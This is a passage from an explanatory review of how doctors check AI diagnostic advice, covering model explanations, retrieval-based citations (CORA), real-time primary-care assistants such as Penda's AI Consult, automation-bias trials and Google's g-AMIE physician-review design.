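A factual error in the model's reasoning gives the doctor a strong reason to doubt the diagnosis. If she checks every fact and finds no errors, the risk of a wrong diagnosis falls only from 20% to 14%. If she found errors equally often in the reasoning for right and wrong diagnoses, the check would not help her tell them apart.

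No study here has measured these rates for doctors, but Xu's experiments give some reason to be cautious. GPT-4V's explanations rarely contained invented signs, even when the diagnosis was wrong. They more often mentioned features that were only partly present or hard to see. A non-specialist checking whether a mole was asymmetrical would probably have agreed that it was, and might not have known that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Fact-checking may work better where the model has misread its input. In the *Radiology* study, the model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts supplied a written description of the image, so many of its errors probably came from misreading the image. A radiologist can check the model's reading herself, but a family doctor may need to ask a radiologist to check it.

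An argument can also be true in every detail and still mislead by omission. A model that diagnoses pneumonia may list the fever and the cough but leave out the swollen ankles and recent weight gain, which suggest heart failure. A specialist would probably ask about them anyway, but a non-specialist may not think to, so she would gain more from an explanation that included the findings against the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues have proposed but not tested a similar aid, a display that shows conflicting features when the doctor's first diagnosis differs from the AI's.

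Lack and colleagues would discourage asking models to give users reasons. They argue that even a faithful explanation of a wrong answer might not lead a doctor to reject the answer, and they cite a study of antidepressant choices in which explanations seemed to make clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In another study they describe, some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Those participants knew enough to check the argument but treated it as a report from a better-informed mind. Lack and colleagues' objection is strongest against products that present the text as the model's thinking. It is weaker against a plain list of findings for and against a diagnosis, which the doctor can compare with the chart without assuming that the model thinks.

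The distinction also affects what she can say if someone later questions her decision. The Federation of State Medical Boards expects her to interpret the AI's output, and the written reasoning seems to do this for her. If she copies it into the notes as the reasons for the model's output, she may be recording something false. She can safely record that she confirmed the fever, heard the crackles and thought pneumonia more likely than heart failure.

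## Citations attached to a language model's answer

A doctor can check a fever against the patient's chart, but many of the reasons a language model gives are general medical claims, such as that a certain drug is the first choice for a rash. A specialist may know whether the claim is true, but a family doctor often doesn't, and the model's own text gives her no independent reason to believe it. A citation can direct her to a passage in a guideline or textbook that people wrote without the model's help. She can read it, see which patients it covers, and cite it in her notes if she has to justify her decision. MYCIN could display its rule about tetracycline and young children but not the medical knowledge behind it, which a cited textbook could have supplied.

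*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, found that checking a model's references reassured family doctors. Whether they should be reassured depends on whether the source exists, supports the specific claim, and is adequate for the decision at hand, three questions that *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes.

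### How a program finds sources before it answers

A language model working alone generates a reference the way it generates any other text, so it may cite an article that doesn't exist. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program first searches a collection of real documents and gives the model what it finds. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe the standard version:

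1. Developers choose the documents, split them into passages and convert each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its content.
2. When a doctor asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are most similar.
3. The language model receives the question together with these passages and writes an answer.

With q standing for the question's numbers and p for a passage's, the usual measure of similarity is:

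similarity = (q1 × p1 + q2 × p2 + …) / (length of q × length of p)

Cosine similarity compares the list of numbers representing a question with the list representing a passage. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. It finds passages on the same topic as the question, which may or may not contain the answer. In one study, eighteen medical experts checked the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions and judged only 22% of them relevant. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, often used irrelevant passages, and their answers were slightly less accurate than without any retrieval. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query improved results on harder exam questions.

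Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built similar repairs into CORA, an assistant for dermatology. Its library holds 72 European guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 case reports. CORA answers a question as follows:

1. A language model plans the search. It may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
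2. The program retrieves the 50 most similar passages.
3. The planning model judges whether they are sufficient and, if not, states what is missing.
4. It rewrites the query to fill that gap and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
5. Another model ranks everything found and passes the best ten passages to the model that will answer.
6. That model, under instructions to use only these passages, gives its answer and lists the ones it used.

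If a question concerned acne in pregnancy and the first search found only general advice on acne, the next search would look for pregnancy.

CORA rated its evidence as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions, and the researchers compared accuracy only on those. Retrieval barely changed GPT-5's accuracy, from 92.7% to 93.0%, but raised the accuracy of Gemma 3, a weaker model, from 76.9% to 85.5%. Both models gained more on cases published after their training, where GPT-5 rose from 77.1% to 80.5%. When a strong model answers familiar questions, retrieval therefore helps mainly by giving the doctor sources to read.

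CORA's list of sources, like a model's step-by-step reasoning, may not show what determined the answer, but the doctor can still judge whether a cited passage supports that answer.

### What 46 physicians did with CORA's answers

The researchers then tested CORA on 46 physicians from 21 countries. Nearly all were trained dermatologists, and three were still residents. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For this study, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model hospitals can install on their own computers.

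The physician first answered alone. She then saw CORA's chosen option and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. She rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed her own. CORA gave no written explanation, so she could judge its answer only by the passages and what she already knew.

| | Right with CORA | Wrong with CORA | All |
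|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 (70.8%) |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 (29.2%) |
| All | 608 (82.6%) | 128 (17.4%) | 736 |

Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 87, or 11.8% of all decisions. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

Some of the gain may have come from considering each question twice. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed. The published counts imply that CORA itself was right in about 87.5% of the decisions. As in Spitzer's experiment with radiologists, the physicians would have scored higher by copying all of CORA's answers.

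### When the sources seemed to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues used two rates to study appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often the physician adopted CORA's answer when she was wrong at first and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her own answer when she was right at first and CORA was wrong.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA | All |
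|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Kept her own right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When a passage seemed to support CORA, physicians were more than twice as likely to accept a correction. They were also far less likely to keep a right answer, giving it up in 15 of 23 cases. Across the whole study, physicians gave up 23 right answers: these 15, two in cases without apparent support, and six in cases where CORA seems to have been right as well.

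The physicians had good reason to be influenced by the passages. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where a passage seemed to support its answer, and in 50 of 75 (67%) where none did. If the physicians had rejected every answer that seemed supported, they would have saved 15 of their own right answers but lost 93 corrections. They may have been too suspicious of answers that seemed unsupported. When they rejected such answers, they kept 23 of their own right answers but missed 33 corrections.

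Even if a citation is usually a sign of a sound answer, it can mislead a doctor when the answer is wrong. Suppose she asks how to treat acne in a pregnant patient, and the program suggests doxycycline and cites a passage stating that it works well for acne. The passage is genuine, accurate and about the right disease and drug, but it doesn't mention pregnancy, when doctors generally avoid doxycycline. The citation could remove doubts she might otherwise have had about the suggestion.

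Chanda and colleagues call this mismatch grounding miscalibration. They slightly overstate the case when they hold that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer, because an outdated guideline can fully support advice that specialists have since abandoned. They also hid the sources' names, so the physicians had little chance to discount an old or weak source, as they might in practice.

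The comparison between supported and unsupported answers was not randomised. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already doubted her own answer may have read them more generously. Her doubt could explain both the rating and the change of mind. The 34.8% figure is also based on 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%. The difference from 92.0% is too large to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't show that the passages caused physicians to give up right answers.

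Family doctors might do better, because they would have fewer right answers to lose, or worse, because they would find it harder to notice that a passage about the right disease omits the decisive detail. The researchers propose an experiment that would settle the question of cause by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match their topic, and by including some answers without passages.

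### How often citations support the claims

For 80.2% of the questions that three physicians rated, a majority judged that at least one of CORA's passages supported its answer. They judged 60.6% of the individual passages supportive. Other systems may do worse, because CORA draws on a small library chosen by experts and the study included only questions that seemed to have sufficient evidence.

Invented references are now a smaller problem in tools that search before they answer. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based tool for clinicians, gave in reply to 150 prompts, and confirmed none as fabricated. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that only 49.34% of ChatGPT-5's citations had fully correct bibliographic details, though the errors counted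 included minor typos. Neither study checked whether the sources supported the claims.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 questions based on four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of the guidelines. They told the models to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked whether each quotation was in the source, and a language model judged whether the quotations fully supported each claim. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 70.

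| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by the quotations | Claims fully supported after a further search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

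Most failures were partial. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. A doctor who saw only the quotation would have to look up the week herself, or trust it because the quotation supported the rest of the sentence. The last column shows that the missing evidence was often in the text the model had received.

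Other failures are rarer but harder for a non-specialist to spot. A model may turn a cautious recommendation into a firm one, or apply advice about people with diabetes to everyone. The judge found one of these two faults in about 8% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims and 4% of GPT-5.4's.

Zhang and colleagues regard their test as close to a best case, since the guidelines contained the answers. They also cite a 2025 audit, SourceCheckup, in which at least half of the responses were not fully supported by their cited web pages. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four models answer 500 biomedical questions from research abstracts, and an automatic classifier found support for only 27% to 41% of the citations. Supplying the correct documents improved the answers but hardly improved the citations, so better search alone may not be enough to fix them.

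These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies counted different units and mostly used software to judge whether a source supported a claim. They also don't measure how often the advice was wrong, since a true claim can have a poor citation and a fully supported claim can be out of date. But a doctor who assumes that a numbered reference proves the sentence before it will often be mistaken.

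### Better ways to show the evidence

The simplest improvement is to display the exact passage so that the doctor doesn't have to search a whole guideline for it. CORA did this and highlighted the relevant sentences, but physicians still abandoned correct answers when the passages seemed convincing. Displaying the passage makes checking quicker but doesn't ensure that the doctor notices what is missing.

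Developers can also link each claim to its own evidence. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to support every point of a claim, most improved somewhat. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a program that checks each statement in an answer separately. The paper also reports a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations considerably more when they were presented as separate claims linked to guidelines. This result concerns trust, and Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust.

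A system could also flag sources that disagree. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *eTracer* with 30 people recruited online, who decided whether sentences in an AI's answers could stand as written. Some sentences had evidence both for and against them in the sources. People recognised the problem with these sentences 27.9% of the time when they had only the plain documents, 23.4% when the display highlighted supporting evidence, and 51.9% when it also marked contradicting evidence in red.

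This is a large improvement, though people still missed almost half of the conflicts. The participants weren't doctors, and only some of the questions were medical. People had made the marks, so they were all correct. The researchers' program found 18 of the 24 naturally occurring contradictions in its test set, so a real display would leave some conflicts unmarked. A doctor might take the absence of red as a sign that the sources agree.

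Chanda and colleagues suggest three more designs, which they have not tested. The system could warn the doctor when its search found little, tell her whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, or require an explicit check before she changes her own answer.

CORA could easily provide the warning, since it already checks whether its evidence is sufficient. But the warning would not have flagged any of CORA's errors in the reader study, where it got about one in eight questions wrong, because every question had passed that check.

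The explicit check would need to be fairly specific. The physicians in the study rated every passage before making their final decision, which a busy doctor may not do, and they still made the 15 reversals. The program could ask the doctor to find the words in the passage that rule out her first choice, instead of asking whether the passage supports the answer. If she can't find any, she has a reason to keep her first answer or ask a specialist.

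## AI assistants used during primary care consultations

The physicians who tested CORA read passages without a patient in the room. A family doctor has to read an AI assistant's advice while she listens, examines and types, often with the next patient waiting, even when the decision is not urgent by the FDA's definition. Whether she can check the advice therefore depends partly on when it appears and how much there is to read.

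### A live list of diagnoses in simulated consultations

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that advises the doctor while the patient is still talking. It transcribes the conversation, searches more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, and displays possible diagnoses with brief reasons. It also suggests questions to ask and examinations to do. The list changes as the consultation goes on, and the doctor is free to ignore it.

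Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations from home with virtual patients, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers chose difficult cases. The virtual patients answered questions and supplied the results of simple examinations, but the doctors could not order scans or laboratory tests. The assistant was visible in 140 randomly chosen consultations and hidden in the other 120. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

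| | Without assistant | With assistant | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the three | 62.3% | 74.6% | 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6) |
| Right diagnosis in first place | 47.8% | 57.0% | 9.2 points (−1.0 to 20.1) |
| First diagnosis agreed with a wrong suggestion | 38.8% | 55.8% | 17.0 points (−2.7 to 36.8) |
| Average length of consultation | 5 min 29 s | 6 min 4 s | 10.7% longer |

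Only the improvement in the first row is statistically convincing. A doctor can include the right answer among her three answers by adding the assistant's suggestion to her own ideas, without deciding between them. That is still useful if it leads her to order the right test, but it doesn't show that she judged the suggestion well.

The third row covers only consultations in which the assistant's main suggestion was wrong. The assistant also ran in the background when it was hidden from doctors, so the researchers could count how often those doctors made the same mistake on their own. The doctors did so quite often, presumably because the cases were misleading for doctors and software alike. The result is inconclusive because the difference between the two groups could be anything from slightly below zero to more than a third of these consultations.

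The published counts also allow a comparison with the assistant's correct suggestions, assuming that every main suggestion the researchers did not class as wrong was correct.

| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor agreed when it was hidden | Doctor agreed when it was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Showing doctors the assistant's suggestion raised their agreement with it by about 17 points whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if they could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones. On the same assumption, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 6 of the 51 consultations where a wrong suggestion was shown, compared with about 14 of the 47 where it was hidden. The counts are small and unadjusted, but they suggest that wrong suggestions displaced some right answers. The doctors still did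 better overall with the suggestions because the assistant was right more often than not.

The comparison also favoured the assistant. The researchers told the doctors not to look anything up, whether or not they had the assistant, whereas a family doctor in her own clinic can open a guideline or ask a colleague, so the experiment can't show how much the assistant adds to these resources. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, provided the licence and is listed among the authors' affiliations. The assistant and the virtual patients both ran on versions of GPT-4o, which may have made the conversations easier for the assistant to interpret than those with real patients.

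The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points, while accuracy fell by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter of cases. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this pattern cautiously because they measured difficulty by how badly unassisted doctors had done. A case that a few doctors happened to get wrong would count as hard, and the next group would probably do better on it even without the assistant. But if the pattern is real, a doctor who already has the right diagnosis may be better off without a list of alternatives.

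The assistant added an average of 35 seconds to each consultation, and the doctors presumably spent some of that time asking the questions it suggested. That left very little time to check its reasons. The doctors also worked in a quiet room with no real patient to examine, so they would probably have even less time in a busy clinic.

### Alerts that check each step in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses an assistant that interrupts only when it detects a serious problem. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who are not doctors but see patients on their own after three years of training and a supervised year. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she had heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She said the tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and that otherwise the child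 "would have just gone home".

The tool, AI Consult, also runs on GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

1. The clinician fills in one part of the patient's electronic record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves to another part.
2. The program sends the record so far to the language model, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines.
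3. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before she continues.
5. She may then change her decision, in which case the program checks it again, or leave it as it is.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The developers then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Even correct, clear advice can therefore be much harder to act on if it arrives a few minutes late.

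The first large study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to see the alerts, while the program ran silently for the rest. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from then rated 5,666 of the records. In the main period, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

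These are substantial improvements, but the raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the difference may reflect better documentation. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters.

### What a green tick or a red alert tells the clinician

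The colours corresponded to the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often raters found an error for each final colour the program gave, including colours that clinicians in the comparison group never saw.

| Last colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A clinician who takes a green tick as approval will be too confident. The raters judged that one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans with a green tick contained an error. In one case, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative to a drug that should not be used in early pregnancy. Penda added the tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert would appear, and in the study it means "no concerns". Wording such as "check complete" would show clinicians that they could go on, without implying that the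 plan was sound.

At first, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the comparison group, where the alerts were hidden. Penda then gave clinicians individual coaching and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%.

This measure is a problem for a clinician who has to answer for her decisions, because rejecting an alert she finds mistaken counts against her just as ignoring good advice does. One clinician complained of red alerts for giving injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. A clinician under pressure to improve her score might give in to such an alert. Penda could reduce the problem by letting her record a reason for keeping her plan and leaving well-founded refusals out of the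 score. The reason would also help her if someone later questioned the decision.

One infant's death shows how alerts can complicate responsibility. The child came to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. This was early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear and the program did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen these alerts. Anyone who later reads such a record will find a correct warning and could blame the clinician for ignoring advice that may never have appeared on the screen.

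### Whether patients did better

In Korom and colleagues' study, 3.8% of the patients whom Penda reached by telephone said they were not feeling better after visits with AI Consult, compared with 4.3% after other visits. The difference could easily be due to chance, and most patients did not answer the follow-up call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a larger study of the tool's effect on patient outcomes at Penda's 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as having failed if a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or was harmed, for instance by a missed diagnosis.

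Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured AI Consult by about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show a benefit but could not rule out a modest one. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was perhaps optimistic because most patients in primary care recover anyway.

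The tool did improve the written record. Independent Kenyan family physicians were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. But it did not clearly improve how clinicians used antibiotics and malaria drugs or treated high blood pressure.

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. In 716 cases, the reviewers thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. They were not in the room, so they may not have known, for example, that a patient had refused a test. Still, the main problem here seems to have been that clinicians did not act on good advice, and a design that only makes doctors more sceptical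 would make this worse.

The two studies also differ on visit length. In the earlier one, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits with many alerts. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The trial added no incentives for using the tool, so clinicians may have spent less time responding to alerts. If so, they saved time by giving less attention to advice that was usually sound. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the study.

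### Flawed advice given to physicians trained in AI

Training might help doctors recognise which alerts to reject. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course on AI. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examines whether such doctors are still vulnerable to this bias when they can choose whether to use the model.

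According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. Those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

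Physicians who never consulted ChatGPT could not have been misled by its errors, so the average difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who did. The trial was small, and everyone in it had taken the course, so it can't show whether the training helped. It does show that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from ChatGPT's errors. They were also free not to consult ChatGPT, but that choice is a weaker safeguard if doctors ask mainly when they are unsure and so least able to spot a mistake.

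The same group has since tested a further safeguard in a trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). The safeguard is a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, meant to make doctors look harder at advice that is more likely to be wrong.

### Whether forming a view first protects the doctor

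Another possible safeguard is to have the doctor reach her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In a randomised trial, Everett and colleagues (2026) compared giving doctors the AI's opinion before they formed their own with giving it afterwards. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues' (2026) summary in *AI CONSILIUM*, doctors diagnosed better in both orders than with conventional resources alone, but the trial did not show that doctors working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

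Those results do not show that forming a view first protected anyone, because protection would be visible only when the AI was wrong. Other experiments suggest the protection is only partial, as it was for Micocci's family doctors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but the rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct initial estimate was about 7%.

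Researchers can measure how far advice moves a person with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a doctor gives to a program's advice is 0 if she keeps her own estimate and 1 if she adopts the advice completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners estimated patients' cancer risk with AI, and the average weight was about 0.54. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 10% and the program puts it at 30%. With a weight of 0.54, her new estimate is 10 + 0.54 × 20, or about 21%. Moving halfway is sensible if the program is about as reliable as she is. But if she refers patients whose risk is above 15%, a wrong figure of 30% is enough to change her decision, even though she gave her own estimate nearly half the weight.

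When the researchers limited the pathology experts' time, the experts relied on the AI more, and their errors after wrong advice were larger but no more frequent. The AI also made up for some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying. The quality of the system may therefore matter more in a short appointment, when a doctor may benefit more from good advice but also be harmed more by bad advice.

### A history taken by AI and reviewed afterwards

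*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that a team at Google designed to separate medical advice from the consultation. It asks the patient about symptoms and history by text, lists possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to distinguish between them. It is not allowed to tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a second program checks every message for such advice before the patient sees it.

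After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both later, at a time that doesn't have to fit the patient's schedule. Only the physician can approve the advice, and she remains accountable for it.

Google designed the review screen after interviewing ten physicians. The patient's main complaint is at the top, the full transcript of the patient interview is on the left, a four-part note is in the middle, and the draft message is on the right. The note covers what the patient reported, the measurable findings, the assessment and the plan. The physician can edit every part of the note and the draft message, but not the transcript. She then either signs off the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

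The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of primary care physicians with less than five years' experience and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions and wrote the same notes. The reviewing physicians had at least five years' experience and had supervised others.

The physicians made better final decisions when they reviewed g-AMIE's work than when they reviewed the clinicians' work. They also preferred g-AMIE's cases, and reviewing them took less time than full consultations had in earlier research. These results are promising, but they reflect the combined performance of drafter and reviewer, so they don't show how often the physicians caught a mistake. If g-AMIE wrote better drafts, the final decisions could be better even if the physicians approved almost everything. Vedadi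 and colleagues also say that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, since few of them normally take histories without being allowed to give advice.

The physician can use the transcript to check whether the patient reported a fever, much as she could trace a fact in MYCIN. The transcript is less useful for finding what is missing. If g-AMIE never asked about recent travel, the physician has to think of the question herself. In one case from the study, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, a failing under the researchers' own criteria. A reviewer would have to add that from her own knowledge.

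### What each design requires of the doctor

| Design | When the advice appears | What there is to read | What the doctor must do before accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish assistant | Throughout the consultation | A changing list of diagnoses, brief reasons and suggested questions | Nothing |
| AI Consult | After she completes part of the record | Nothing for green, an optional note for yellow, a reason and an action for red | Acknowledge a red alert |
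| ChatGPT in Qazi's trial | When she asks | The model's answer | Nothing |
| g-AMIE | After the interview, before the patient gets any advice | A four-part note, a draft message and the transcript | Sign off the message, after any edits |

AI Consult has the most practical timing for a generalist during a consultation. She reads very little unless the program finds a problem, and she has already written down her own view, so each alert serves as a second opinion. She can also still change the plan without embarrassment when the alert appears. The Spanish assistant gives her more ideas in a difficult case, but she has to read them when she should be listening to the patient, and they can influence her before she has formed a view.

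None of these designs makes the doctor check anything. She can acknowledge a red alert or sign off a message with one click without reading it, in which case even the best format of explanation doesn't help her.

Google's design gives the physician the material to check a case properly, and the time to do so if her employer doesn't rush her. Its weakness is that she starts from a finished assessment. She could instead read the transcript and enter her own leading diagnosis before seeing g-AMIE's. That would take longer and, judging by the other experiments, would protect her only partly, but she would notice when her diagnosis differed from the system's.
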